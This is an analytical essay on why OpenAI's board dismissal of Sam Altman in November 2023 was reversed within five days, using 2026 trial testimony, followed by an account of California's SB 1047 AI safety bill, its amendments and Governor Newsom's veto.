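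OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so outsiders cannot see what evidence supports the findings or what the summary left out. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had never learned what really happened. Altman testified that he had agreed to come back only if the old board left and the new one was "stable" and "would work with me". Taylor and Summers therefore owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back, which put the committee in an awkward position. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and some findings favour the old board, which suggests that the summary was not written simply to please Altman.

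David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who had also run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, took a harder view of the conduct the directors alleged. Testifying for Musk, he told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. Still, his testimony is some evidence that someone with long experience of nonprofits could have reached the same decision as the four directors.

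### What an experienced board could have done

Trautman and Foster argue in a scholarly article that OpenAI is so important to society that it may need "the most experienced and talented corporate governance of any U.S. corporation". They disclose that one of them has spent decades promoting good corporate governance and finds it "impossible to justify" that OpenAI did not recruit experienced directors in the months before the crisis. They relied mainly on press reports, and their article came out before the depositions and the trial.

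Trautman and Foster's complaint about recruitment is fair, but it applies to the whole board and not just the four who voted, because the full board appointed new directors. If the board was deadlocked, experience on one side would not have broken the deadlock. The new directors would also have had views about Altman. A board of respected executives might have handled a dismissal more smoothly, or might have kept him, and their argument does not show which.

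OpenAI evidently agreed that the board needed more experience. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. All three sat on the boards of other companies. But according to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

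Experience would probably have helped the board most with early steps that needed no secrecy. After the launch of ChatGPT, the board could have required written notice of major releases, regular meetings without the chief executive, and a way for staff to report problems to directors. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline and new governance guidelines only after the review. With such a channel in 2022, Murati would not have had to pass her screenshots through Sutskever, and the directors would have had a record built up over a year. However, a board with several members friendly to Altman might have voted the rules down.

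By the autumn of 2023 the board had worse options. An experienced board would normally have hired a law firm to interview witnesses and check the memo's claims. But each interview would have risked alerting Altman, and the witnesses named in the memo worked for a company he ran. Lawyers could still have read the documents the directors already had, marked which claims were first-hand, and dropped the rumours about Y Combinator and Stripe. That would have carried less risk and could have been done in secret.

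The directors could still have given Altman a hearing. They could have suspended him, then told him the main allegations and announced an inquiry with an end date, so that he learned of the case only after losing the power to interfere with it. A suspension might have angered the staff just as much, and Altman could have used the time to rally support. But it would have answered the complaint that nobody heard his side, and it would have let the board reinstate him without reversing a dismissal.

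Consulting Microsoft a week before dismissing Altman would have been dangerous if the directors expected it to defend him. But they signed the decision on 16 November and announced it on the 17th, and an experienced board would probably have used the time between to prepare separate explanations for Microsoft and the staff, to deliver just before or alongside the public statement. How much the directors could safely explain was partly a legal question.

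The directors also needed Murati's public support. They had chosen her to run the company, and she had supplied much of the evidence, but they had not made sure that she would tell her colleagues about it. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and did not understand that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision". Murati blamed the directors, saying that their process was not transparent or trustworthy. A board that had replaced a chief executive before would probably have asked her in advance what she was willing to say, and looked for someone else if the answer was nothing. Secrecy explains little of this error, because Murati already knew about the complaints.

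Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the failure to foresee the staff's revolt. When Eddy read Sutskever a newspaper's claim that he had expected employees to cheer, he denied it, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since its founding and knew its researchers far better than an outside director could. A seasoned director might have asked him how the staff would react, but Sutskever would probably have said that they would not feel strongly.

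## Why Altman's dismissal was reversed in five days

### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI's board published its statement on Friday 17 November 2023. According to Fan and Nguyen, the directors claimed to have conducted "a deliberative review process" and said they no longer had confidence in Sam Altman. They gave no example of what he had concealed. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman lost the chairmanship and was supposed to stay as president, but he resigned that day. He said Murati was the only manager who had known of the plan.

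Microsoft had no warning. Satya Nadella had to leave a meeting to hear the news, The Wealth Advisor reports, and he asked for a reason but never got a full explanation.

On Saturday, news outlets reported that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and staff were pressing for it. Nadella was preparing in case they did not return. By that day he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to internal documents described by California Insider.

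The directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, Ilya Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition. He placed the discussion on Saturday or Sunday and did not know whether Helen Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who co-founded Anthropic, joined a call with the board. They were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account when the transcript came out.

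These talks are hard to reconcile with the reports that the board wanted Altman back. The directors may have been exploring both options, or the reports may have come from people who hoped to pressure them into reinstating him. In either case, they were still discussing who should lead OpenAI a day or two after dismissing Altman, and a board with practice in replacing chief executives would have settled that first.

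On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. He had experience running a technology company, but his appointment did not calm the staff.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed an open letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They also demanded two new lead independent directors, and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board in July. The first name on the letter was Murati, the board's first choice to succeed Altman. Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon came next, and all three were senior managers who figured in Sutskever's memo against Altman.

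Sutskever signed too, three days after the dismissal he had voted for. He told the jury in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He had shares in OpenAI but said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing them that weekend.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but without their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. The four directors did not lose everything, since one kept his seat, Altman had no board vote until March 2024, and the new board commissioned the WilmerHale review.

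### Toner's remark about the mission

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Critics of the board often cite Toner's reply. Sutskever testified that she said it would be consistent, and that she put it even more directly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought that destroying OpenAI at that point was "definitely" not consistent with the mission.

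Two weeks later, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that she had been responding to an OpenAI lawyer who was pressing the directors to resign. In her words, quoted by Futurism, the lawyer claimed "it would be illegal for us not to resign immediately". The lawyer argued that if the company fell apart, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties, the legal duties directors owe to the organisation they serve. *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reports that she called this an intimidation tactic. According to The Decoder, she also explained that the charity's mission did not "by definition" need the for-profit company.

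Her reasoning fits OpenAI's commitments. The directors served a charity whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks, benefits humanity. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, by scholars of corporate governance, calls this clause strange, but the clause implies that the charity could fulfil its mission without the company.

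The remark also made some sense as a bargaining position. If the directors had been certain to back down whenever the company was in danger, Altman's supporters could have won by endangering it.

Toner's remark was still a poor thing to say to executives whose jobs and shares depended on the company. A more experienced director would probably have answered the lawyer's legal point and told the executives how the board meant to keep OpenAI running. The mistake may have hardened opinion against the board, but it did not start the revolt, because the executives were already demanding Altman's return when she made it.

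It also suited people who blamed ideology. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Toner replied that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work, and the WilmerHale review later supported her account.

### Why the votes were not enough

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody went to court to overturn their decision. They lost because that right covered only his job, while other people controlled most of what made OpenAI valuable.

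Fan and Nguyen write that investors in start-ups usually insist on board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. A dismissal therefore tends to have the main investors' support before anyone announces it. OpenAI's investors had no seats, so four directors could dismiss Altman without them, but the company still depended on the investors' money and computers.

Microsoft was the most important of these investors. Part of its investment was computing power, which OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and Robison reports that Microsoft was quickly working to use this as a bargaining chip. Nadella had thought about the risk of depending on OpenAI well before the crisis. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes a 2022 email in which he wrote that spending so much without "control of destiny" made no sense. He wanted a new agreement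 that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how.

During the crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, he said he had been trying to reassure customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. He also testified that Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. The board therefore could not threaten Microsoft with the loss of everything it had paid for, while Microsoft could offer OpenAI's researchers a place to continue their work.

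That offer solved a problem that usually weakens a staff revolt. A researcher who resigns alone loses colleagues and access to large computers, and may gain nothing. Microsoft had assured all of OpenAI's employees of jobs, so they could threaten to leave together and expect to keep working together. *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023) quotes Yaron Nili, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, who said that protecting a specialised workforce is "mission crucial" for a Silicon Valley board and that he did not think he had ever seen employees act so swiftly and strongly.

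The staff also had money at stake. Many were waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that, according to press reports at the time, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Moving to Microsoft would not have saved the sale if OpenAI collapsed, so the threat to leave made most financial sense as a way to get Altman back. This does not prove that the signatories acted for money, and they may also have admired Altman or feared for their work.

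Toner gave two further reasons in 2024. She said that the staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the company's destruction, and that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. She has an interest in explanations that do not involve her own mistakes, but the first reason counts against the board, which could have offered the staff a third possibility.

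Some of the experts who criticised the board's inexperience also thought its position was nearly impossible. Scholars writing for INSEAD Knowledge said the board had limited experience and too few "corporate heavyweights" to manage the relationship with Microsoft. But they also argued that it had been "set up to fail" by OpenAI's founders, because it had to oversee both a charity and a business while the founders on it were drifting apart. They said the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit. That is true of D'Angelo and McCauley, who joined in 2018, but not of Toner, who joined in 2021, two years after OpenAI created the for-profit company.

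They would have given the company its own board, sharing some members with the charity's. Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, told Hood and colleagues that investors would never again put money into such a structure without more power to oversee it. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee might have brought problems to the directors earlier, but it would not have given them another supplier of computing power or replacement staff.

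### The testimony of 2026

Nadella made the best-known criticism of the board at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he said a director should have contacted him before the dismissal, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He said he could not get clear answers about the directors' specific reasons, and suspected that "jealousies" had played a part.

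Nadella has run one of the world's largest companies for years, so his opinion of how to treat a partner deserves respect. But he had strong reasons to describe the crisis as he did. Musk had also sued Microsoft, alleging that it helped OpenAI abandon its charitable mission, and Nadella's account of being kept in the dark by the board made it seem less likely that Microsoft controlled the board. Microsoft also had an investment to protect and wanted Altman's team to stay together, or as Nadella testified, "We wanted to hang on to the band."

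Nadella also influenced the choice of the next board. According to WIRED, he testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join as directors if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described these as suggestions, but a partner with no board seat had become influential enough to comment on the board's membership. This supports the structural explanation more than the charge of amateurism.

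His complaint about the missing reasons is more damaging to the board because other evidence supports it. Altman also testified that the directors had offered him little justification, according to Quartz (2026), though he was a defendant and had his reputation to protect. The public statement, which OpenAI's staff could read, contained no specific reason either.

Sutskever repeated in court that his fellow board members had rushed the process and lacked experience, and added that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". His shares in OpenAI were by then worth about $7 billion, so he stood to gain from the company's success. But he also defended his vote, saying that a company cannot reach a grand goal when its executives lack correct information, and WIRED thought this strengthened Musk's case against Altman.

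Bad legal advice could explain the reversal instead of inexperience, though the two can overlap. Novice directors may choose the wrong lawyers or follow cautious advice too closely, as the managers of Effective Ventures did after FTX. Advice to say as little as possible would have reduced the risk that Altman would sue over an accusation of lying, but it would also have left staff guessing what he had done wrong. Sutskever's brief criticism does not show that the board's lawyers gave this advice.

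In *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, an analysis for the legal news service Law360, Atkins (2026) reports that experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause than poor legal advice. They seem right, because lawyers can tell a board whether it may dismiss a chief executive and how to word the announcement, but finding a successor whom the staff will follow is the directors' job. This does not settle whether inexperience was to blame, however, because "poor governance" can mean that the directors governed badly or that nobody could have governed well under OpenAI's structure.

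The trial ended without a judgement on any of this because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached their verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

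Musk said he would appeal, and Bloomberg Law describes his core claims as untested. Even a ruling on those claims would not have decided whether the four directors handled Altman's dismissal well, because the claims concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

### What better preparation might have changed

An experienced board with the same aims, evidence and votes could have acted differently that week by explaining its decision, securing a successor, and giving Microsoft notice shortly before the announcement.

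On Friday, the directors could have given a fuller explanation without exposing Murati as a source, by publishing their complaints about the launch of ChatGPT and OpenAI's start-up fund. Some employees would have found these complaints petty, since ChatGPT had made the company famous. Others might have waited to hear more before signing anything, and Nadella would have had less reason to attribute the dismissal to jealousy.

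A prepared successor would probably have made more difference. Paul Washington of The Conference Board, a think tank that studies corporate boards, told Hood and colleagues that succession planning was the most important lesson of the affair. If Murati had supported the decision, the staff would have heard the case for it from a senior colleague they knew. Appointing Shear from the start would at least have avoided a second change of chief executive in three days, although the staff still would not have known him.

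By making the weekend calmer, both steps might also have kept Sutskever with the other three directors for longer, since he changed sides because he thought the company was about to be destroyed. A united board with a working chief executive might then have negotiated a public report from the review, or kept two or three of its members instead of one.

A short warning to Microsoft would probably have achieved less. Nadella would have been less surprised, but he testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and a warning would not have changed that. Even if the board had prepared well, Microsoft would still have had its computers, the staff would still have had their shares, and Brockman would still have been loyal to Altman.

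Experienced boards also face this kind of upheaval. Jill Fisch, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hood and colleagues that chaos follows "almost any time" a company changes its leader abruptly. Rebecca Givan, who studies labour relations at Rutgers University, pointed to Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain that ousted its longtime president, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014. Employees and customers protested for several weeks until he got his job back. The case shows that such a dismissal can fail without novice directors, a charity in control or a partner like Microsoft, though a single case chosen for its similarity cannot show how often such dismissals fail.

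The most likely benefit of experience was therefore a slower crisis and a better settlement. To remove Altman permanently, the board would have needed much of the staff to accept his dismissal and Microsoft to keep supplying the company without him. Nobody can rule that out, because the staff never heard the board's full case. But even well-informed employees could have preferred a successful chief executive and a generous offer from Microsoft to a board whose complaints were about its own access to information.

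### The directors who followed

The new board had far more prestige than the old one because it included Summers and Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board. But the specialists interviewed in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) were unimpressed. Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, said it needed people who really understood AI. The recruiter Patricia Lenkov wanted more directors, with legal, cybersecurity and governance experience. She also thought the board should draw up a succession plan, including "a Plan C", and declare its unequivocal support for Altman.

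The board grew, and by May 2026 the charity had eight directors, including Altman. Summers had resigned in November 2025 after the release of emails between him and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to Courthouse News, all of the eight except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the for-profit company. This overlap between the two boards is still close to the arrangement that the scholars at INSEAD had criticised.

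Under these directors OpenAI avoided another public fight over its leadership. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" with the board and had grown the company beyond his expectations. As an example, he cited a 2024 deal with Reddit, a company in which Altman owns a stake. Altman recused himself from approving the deal but stepped in to calm the negotiations when they seemed likely to end in a lawsuit. Taylor had a strong reason to praise Altman, because he chairs OpenAI and Musk was suing it, and he may not have known about things Altman hadn't told him.

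The board's largest decision was the 2025 recapitalisation, which, according to The Free Press Journal, turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The trial revealed little about how the board had negotiated the change, because the judge disallowed most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the role of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

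Completing such a complicated transaction without a revolt probably took skill. But the new directors were working with their chief executive, staff and largest investor, while the old ones had tried to overrule all three. Altman had agreed to return only if the new board would work with him. Supporters of the new board may conclude that its members had learned from experience to avoid a hopeless fight. Critics may answer that the members never wanted to fight. OpenAI disbanded its long-term safety team in May 2024, which gives the critics some reason to think that the two boards had different priorities. A fair comparison would need a board of veterans who also wanted Altman gone, which OpenAI has never had.

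## SB 1047 from introduction to veto, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have put safety duties into law instead of leaving them to company boards. In June, a group of current and former employees of AI companies warned in an open letter that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee quoted the letter at the top of their analysis of the bill. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

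### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the June text defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, using computing power worth over $100 million. The staff knew of no existing model that large. Training a covered model further with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations created a new covered model.

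The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify the tests they would run and the conditions under which they would shut the model down. After training, developers had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by an AI acting on its own, if the same act by a human would be a serious or violent felony. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

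The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The June text capped the penalty at 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Courts could also award damages or order a shutdown, but only after harm had occurred or when public safety was in imminent danger. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

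The bill also required data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records on them for seven years. It called for the state to set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

### The senator and the sponsors

In California, outside groups called sponsors can propose a bill and campaign for it, while a legislator introduces it as its author. Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, was an experienced legislator who had already won hard fights over housing. According to the New York Times, the idea for SB 1047 came from "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where he met young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists.

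Some of the people who talked to Wiener were very new to politics. According to someone who knows her, one woman who explained AI risk to him had not realised that states had senators, and planned what to say on the drive to his office. Wiener took her argument seriously anyway, so her inexperience did no harm at that stage.

The bill had three official sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of a research group led by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher. Encode Justice was a youth movement that teenagers had founded about four years earlier. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared, had come up with the idea for CalCompute. The first two had little experience passing laws, while the third came from more conventional politics.

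The newcomers nevertheless made the kind of bargain that their counterparts in Washington had failed to make with Ted Lieu. They gained an ally by adding a public computing cluster, which another group wanted, to their bill. Encode Justice also recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as the policy writer Dean Ball noted in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024). Ball, who opposed the bill, thought these actors just disliked AI and that some did not believe in catastrophic risk. That makes recruiting them more impressive politically, because a coalition made up only of people who believe in catastrophic risk is usually small.

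Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety also knew how to address people who did not share the movement's worst fears. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people could support the bill without finding a "terminator" scenario plausible, because AI might help hackers take down critical infrastructure.

### Two rounds of amendments

In June the privacy committee's changes answered some objections but also made the bill stricter. Start-ups feared that the rules would apply to them, and the committee's staff replied that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify, feared that they would have to build in a kill switch. The staff replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and wrote that "the open source community can rest easy". The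 committee also gave open-source developers a seat on a new Board of Frontier Models. But it removed an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, and it required outside audits.

The August changes were more favourable to developers. CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces the legislature's digests of successive versions of the bill, and *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the new standard of care.

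| Provision | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model is safe | "Reasonable care" |
| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general |
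| Supervision | New Frontier Model Division with power to charge fees | Attorney general, plus the Board of Frontier Models to approve changes in the definition of a covered model |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| CalCompute | State hires consultants to create it | Consortium writes a plan, if the budget pays for it |

Developers already owed "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, to anyone their products might injure. Kohler and Klaus (2024) therefore argue in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that the final bill mostly clarified an existing duty. Removing the perjury clause eliminated the threat of a criminal case over paperwork, and dropping the Frontier Model Division addressed complaints about a new bureaucracy. Only the audits became more demanding, because they would start two years earlier.

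Many of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to a TechCrunch report cited by IAPP. Wiener did not accept all of the company's suggestions, but on 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

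The amendments did not reduce the number of votes against the bill. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the Senate first passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. Two Assembly committees then approved it by 8–0 and 9–1. On 28 August the full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the official history on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Many accounts give other figures, probably taken from two press releases that Wiener's office issued at the time, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (49–15) and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (29–9).

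Votes against SB 1047 in the Senate grew from one in May to nine in August, even though the bill had become easier on developers. Up to seven of the new opponents may not have voted in May. The bill still won three quarters of the chamber against opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the campaign for it did not fail at ordinary legislative work.

### What the campaign may have done wrong

Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill because it was "simply biting off more than it could chew". He wrote that only the liability rules, among the bill's main parts, received much public debate, and that hardly anyone discussed the requirement for data centres to check their customers. He suggested separate bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

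Kohler and Klaus, who are friendlier to the bill, also criticise the first draft. They think it attracted so much hostility partly because it contained perjury penalties it arguably did not need, and unfamiliar legal language that could have had large effects on open-source models. The perjury clause is the clearest avoidable error in this case. Wiener's side dropped it in August without losing anything essential, so it could have left it out in February and denied opponents an easy target for six months. But Wiener, the experienced partner, was responsible for the text, so the sponsors' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

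Supporters reply that they had already weakened the bill, and that the companies ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. They challenged Ball to name any opponents who would have accepted a slightly weaker version. That is a good answer if the aim was to win over Google or Andreessen Horowitz, which might have fought any binding rule. It is less convincing about Newsom, the only person the campaign still had to persuade after August. By his own count, he signed 17 other AI bills that year. One requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, with no exemption for small or open-source developers, so he was evidently willing to regulate them.

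The campaign's critics also say that it started working with open-source developers and start-ups too late. The dates of the concessions partly support this, since the main reassurances came in June and August, four to six months after the first draft. By then many programmers had made up their minds. In August Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the bill's kill switch would devastate open-source AI, although the privacy committee had explained two months earlier that the switch did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded.

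Supporters call Li's claim false and see it as proof that concessions were useless. But open-source developers also had a worry that better communication could not have removed. Under the June text, a developer had to consider the risk from modified copies of its model as well as from the original. If someone downloaded a model and trained it further with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the result still counted as a derivative of that model. A company that publishes its model cannot monitor and stop such changes as it could if the model stayed on its own servers. The August change to "materially enable" narrowed this responsibility without ending it. Earlier meetings might have produced a better text and fewer angry posts, but the two sides disagreed about whether anyone should be free to publish a very powerful model at all.

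The next charge concerns one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, which belonged to the network of AI safety groups that had grown up around effective altruism. Effective altruism was still an easy target two years after FTX collapsed. Some of the celebrities who supported the bill also had links to the network, such as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who is married to the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley. Hendrycks also held shares in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, and opponents argued that he stood to profit from a law that required safety audits.

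Hendrycks gave up the shares after the criticism began, and says he had also turned down about $20 million of equity in xAI, which he advised on safety. Supporters take this as proof that he was not in it for the money, and it is good evidence of his motives. But he could have sold the shares before the bill was introduced and spared the campaign this criticism. Professional lobbyists routinely look for such conflicts, and Effective Ventures' trouble with the Charity Commission had recently given people in the movement a reason to do the same. The mistake clearly shows inexperience, but it was probably minor, since the Assembly passed the bill after the controversy and Newsom did not need Hendrycks's shares as a reason to veto it.

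The criticism most relevant to the veto is that the campaign did not work to secure Newsom's support before the bill reached him. The evidence for this is indirect. In September, after the legislature had finalized the text, he warned publicly that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on smaller developers. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* shows that he received it on 9 September, and he took 20 days to decide. If the campaign had known of his objections in June, it could have tried to address them while the bill could still be amended. One supporter concluded soon after the veto that another attempt would need close coordination with Newsom, or he would veto that too.

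Other supporters think that no preparation would have helped, because Newsom vetoed the bill to please his allies and gave a reason he did not believe. Even if they are right, an experienced lobbyist might have found out in the spring who those allies were and what they wanted. But Newsom had no duty to reveal his position early, and he may not have had a position yet. Wiener had as much reason as anyone to ask him, and he knew how Sacramento works.

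The last alleged error is that the campaign relied on disputed polls. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that Californians supported the bill by 59% to 20%. Opponents called its questions slanted, and supporters said the same of a poll the opponents published. The institute then wrote a new question with Ball and varied the order of the arguments. This time 62% were in favour and 25% against, so the lead shrank only from 39 points to 37.

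Working with an opponent on the joint poll's question was a clever way to settle the complaint about wording. A more serious problem is that most voters had not thought about the bill and did not care much about it, so Newsom could veto it without fear of losing them. He did so on a Sunday, which Ball thought was meant to attract as little attention as possible. If Ball was right, the bill's popularity affected when Newsom announced the veto but not whether he issued it. Experienced politicians usually know the difference between a popular position and one that people will vote on, and the campaign may have overestimated the value of its poll.

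### The opposition

The companies that opposed the bill had much more money than its sponsors and were important to California's economy. They argued that it would hurt the state's competitiveness, damage open-source development and intrude on national security, which is a federal matter. Andreessen Horowitz ran the most visible campaign. Supporters of the bill accused the firm of misrepresenting it, but doubted that the firm influenced Newsom as much as investors who worked quietly did.

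Supporters pointed to the stock market as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. On the Monday after the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave SB 1047 a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have lifted these shares noticeably if investors had expected the bill to do serious harm. This suggests that investors did not expect much damage to large companies. It is weaker evidence about small developers, although supporters argue that Nvidia would also have suffered if start-ups had bought fewer chips.

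Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, surprised supporters by opposing the bill. She and Wiener were both Democrats representing San Francisco. Other members of Congress wrote a letter against the bill, and both the letter and Pelosi's statement cited Li. Some supporters suspected that Pelosi wanted to deny Wiener a success because he might run for her seat, but they offered no proof. Her opposition made it easier for Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto a bill that the Democratic legislature had passed.

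Disagreement among scientists had a similar effect, and more skillful lobbying could not have resolved it. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was one of the bill's most outspoken supporters. Li opposed it. Supporters complained that she had founded a company worth more than $1 billion with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which neither her article nor the politicians who cited it mentioned. Her financial interest is a reason to treat her argument with caution, as Hendrycks's shares were for his. But for Newsom, it was enough that a famous Californian researcher opposed the bill.

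### What Newsom said and what he may have meant

In his veto message Newsom remained open to regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill selected models only by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

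Newsom's point about small models has some merit. Under the June text, the bill could not cover a model that cost $50 million to train, however dangerous it turned out to be, unless the model was built on a larger one. Only the legislature could change that. But the threshold was there to protect small developers, and Newsom had worried in September that the bill would frighten them before he objected that it left them out. Supporters found this so contradictory that several called the veto message dishonest. They said that nobody on either side had wanted stricter rules for small models, and that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that had them.

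A more charitable reading is that Newsom wanted to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies build it. A hospital or bank that used a model for important decisions would have duties regardless of the model's size. This position is coherent, and the other AI bills he signed fit it fairly well. The bill's supporters answer that it doesn't address the danger they had in mind, because someone building a biological weapon won't obey rules about permitted uses. Ball believed that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI, but he also disliked regulating uses because he expected it to burden ordinary businesses with too much paperwork.

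Supporters of the bill themselves attribute the veto mainly to Newsom's friends and donors. They name Ron Conway, a technology investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. They also name Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of advisers including Li would help the state develop rules for AI, which supporters saw as a reward for the bill's opponents.

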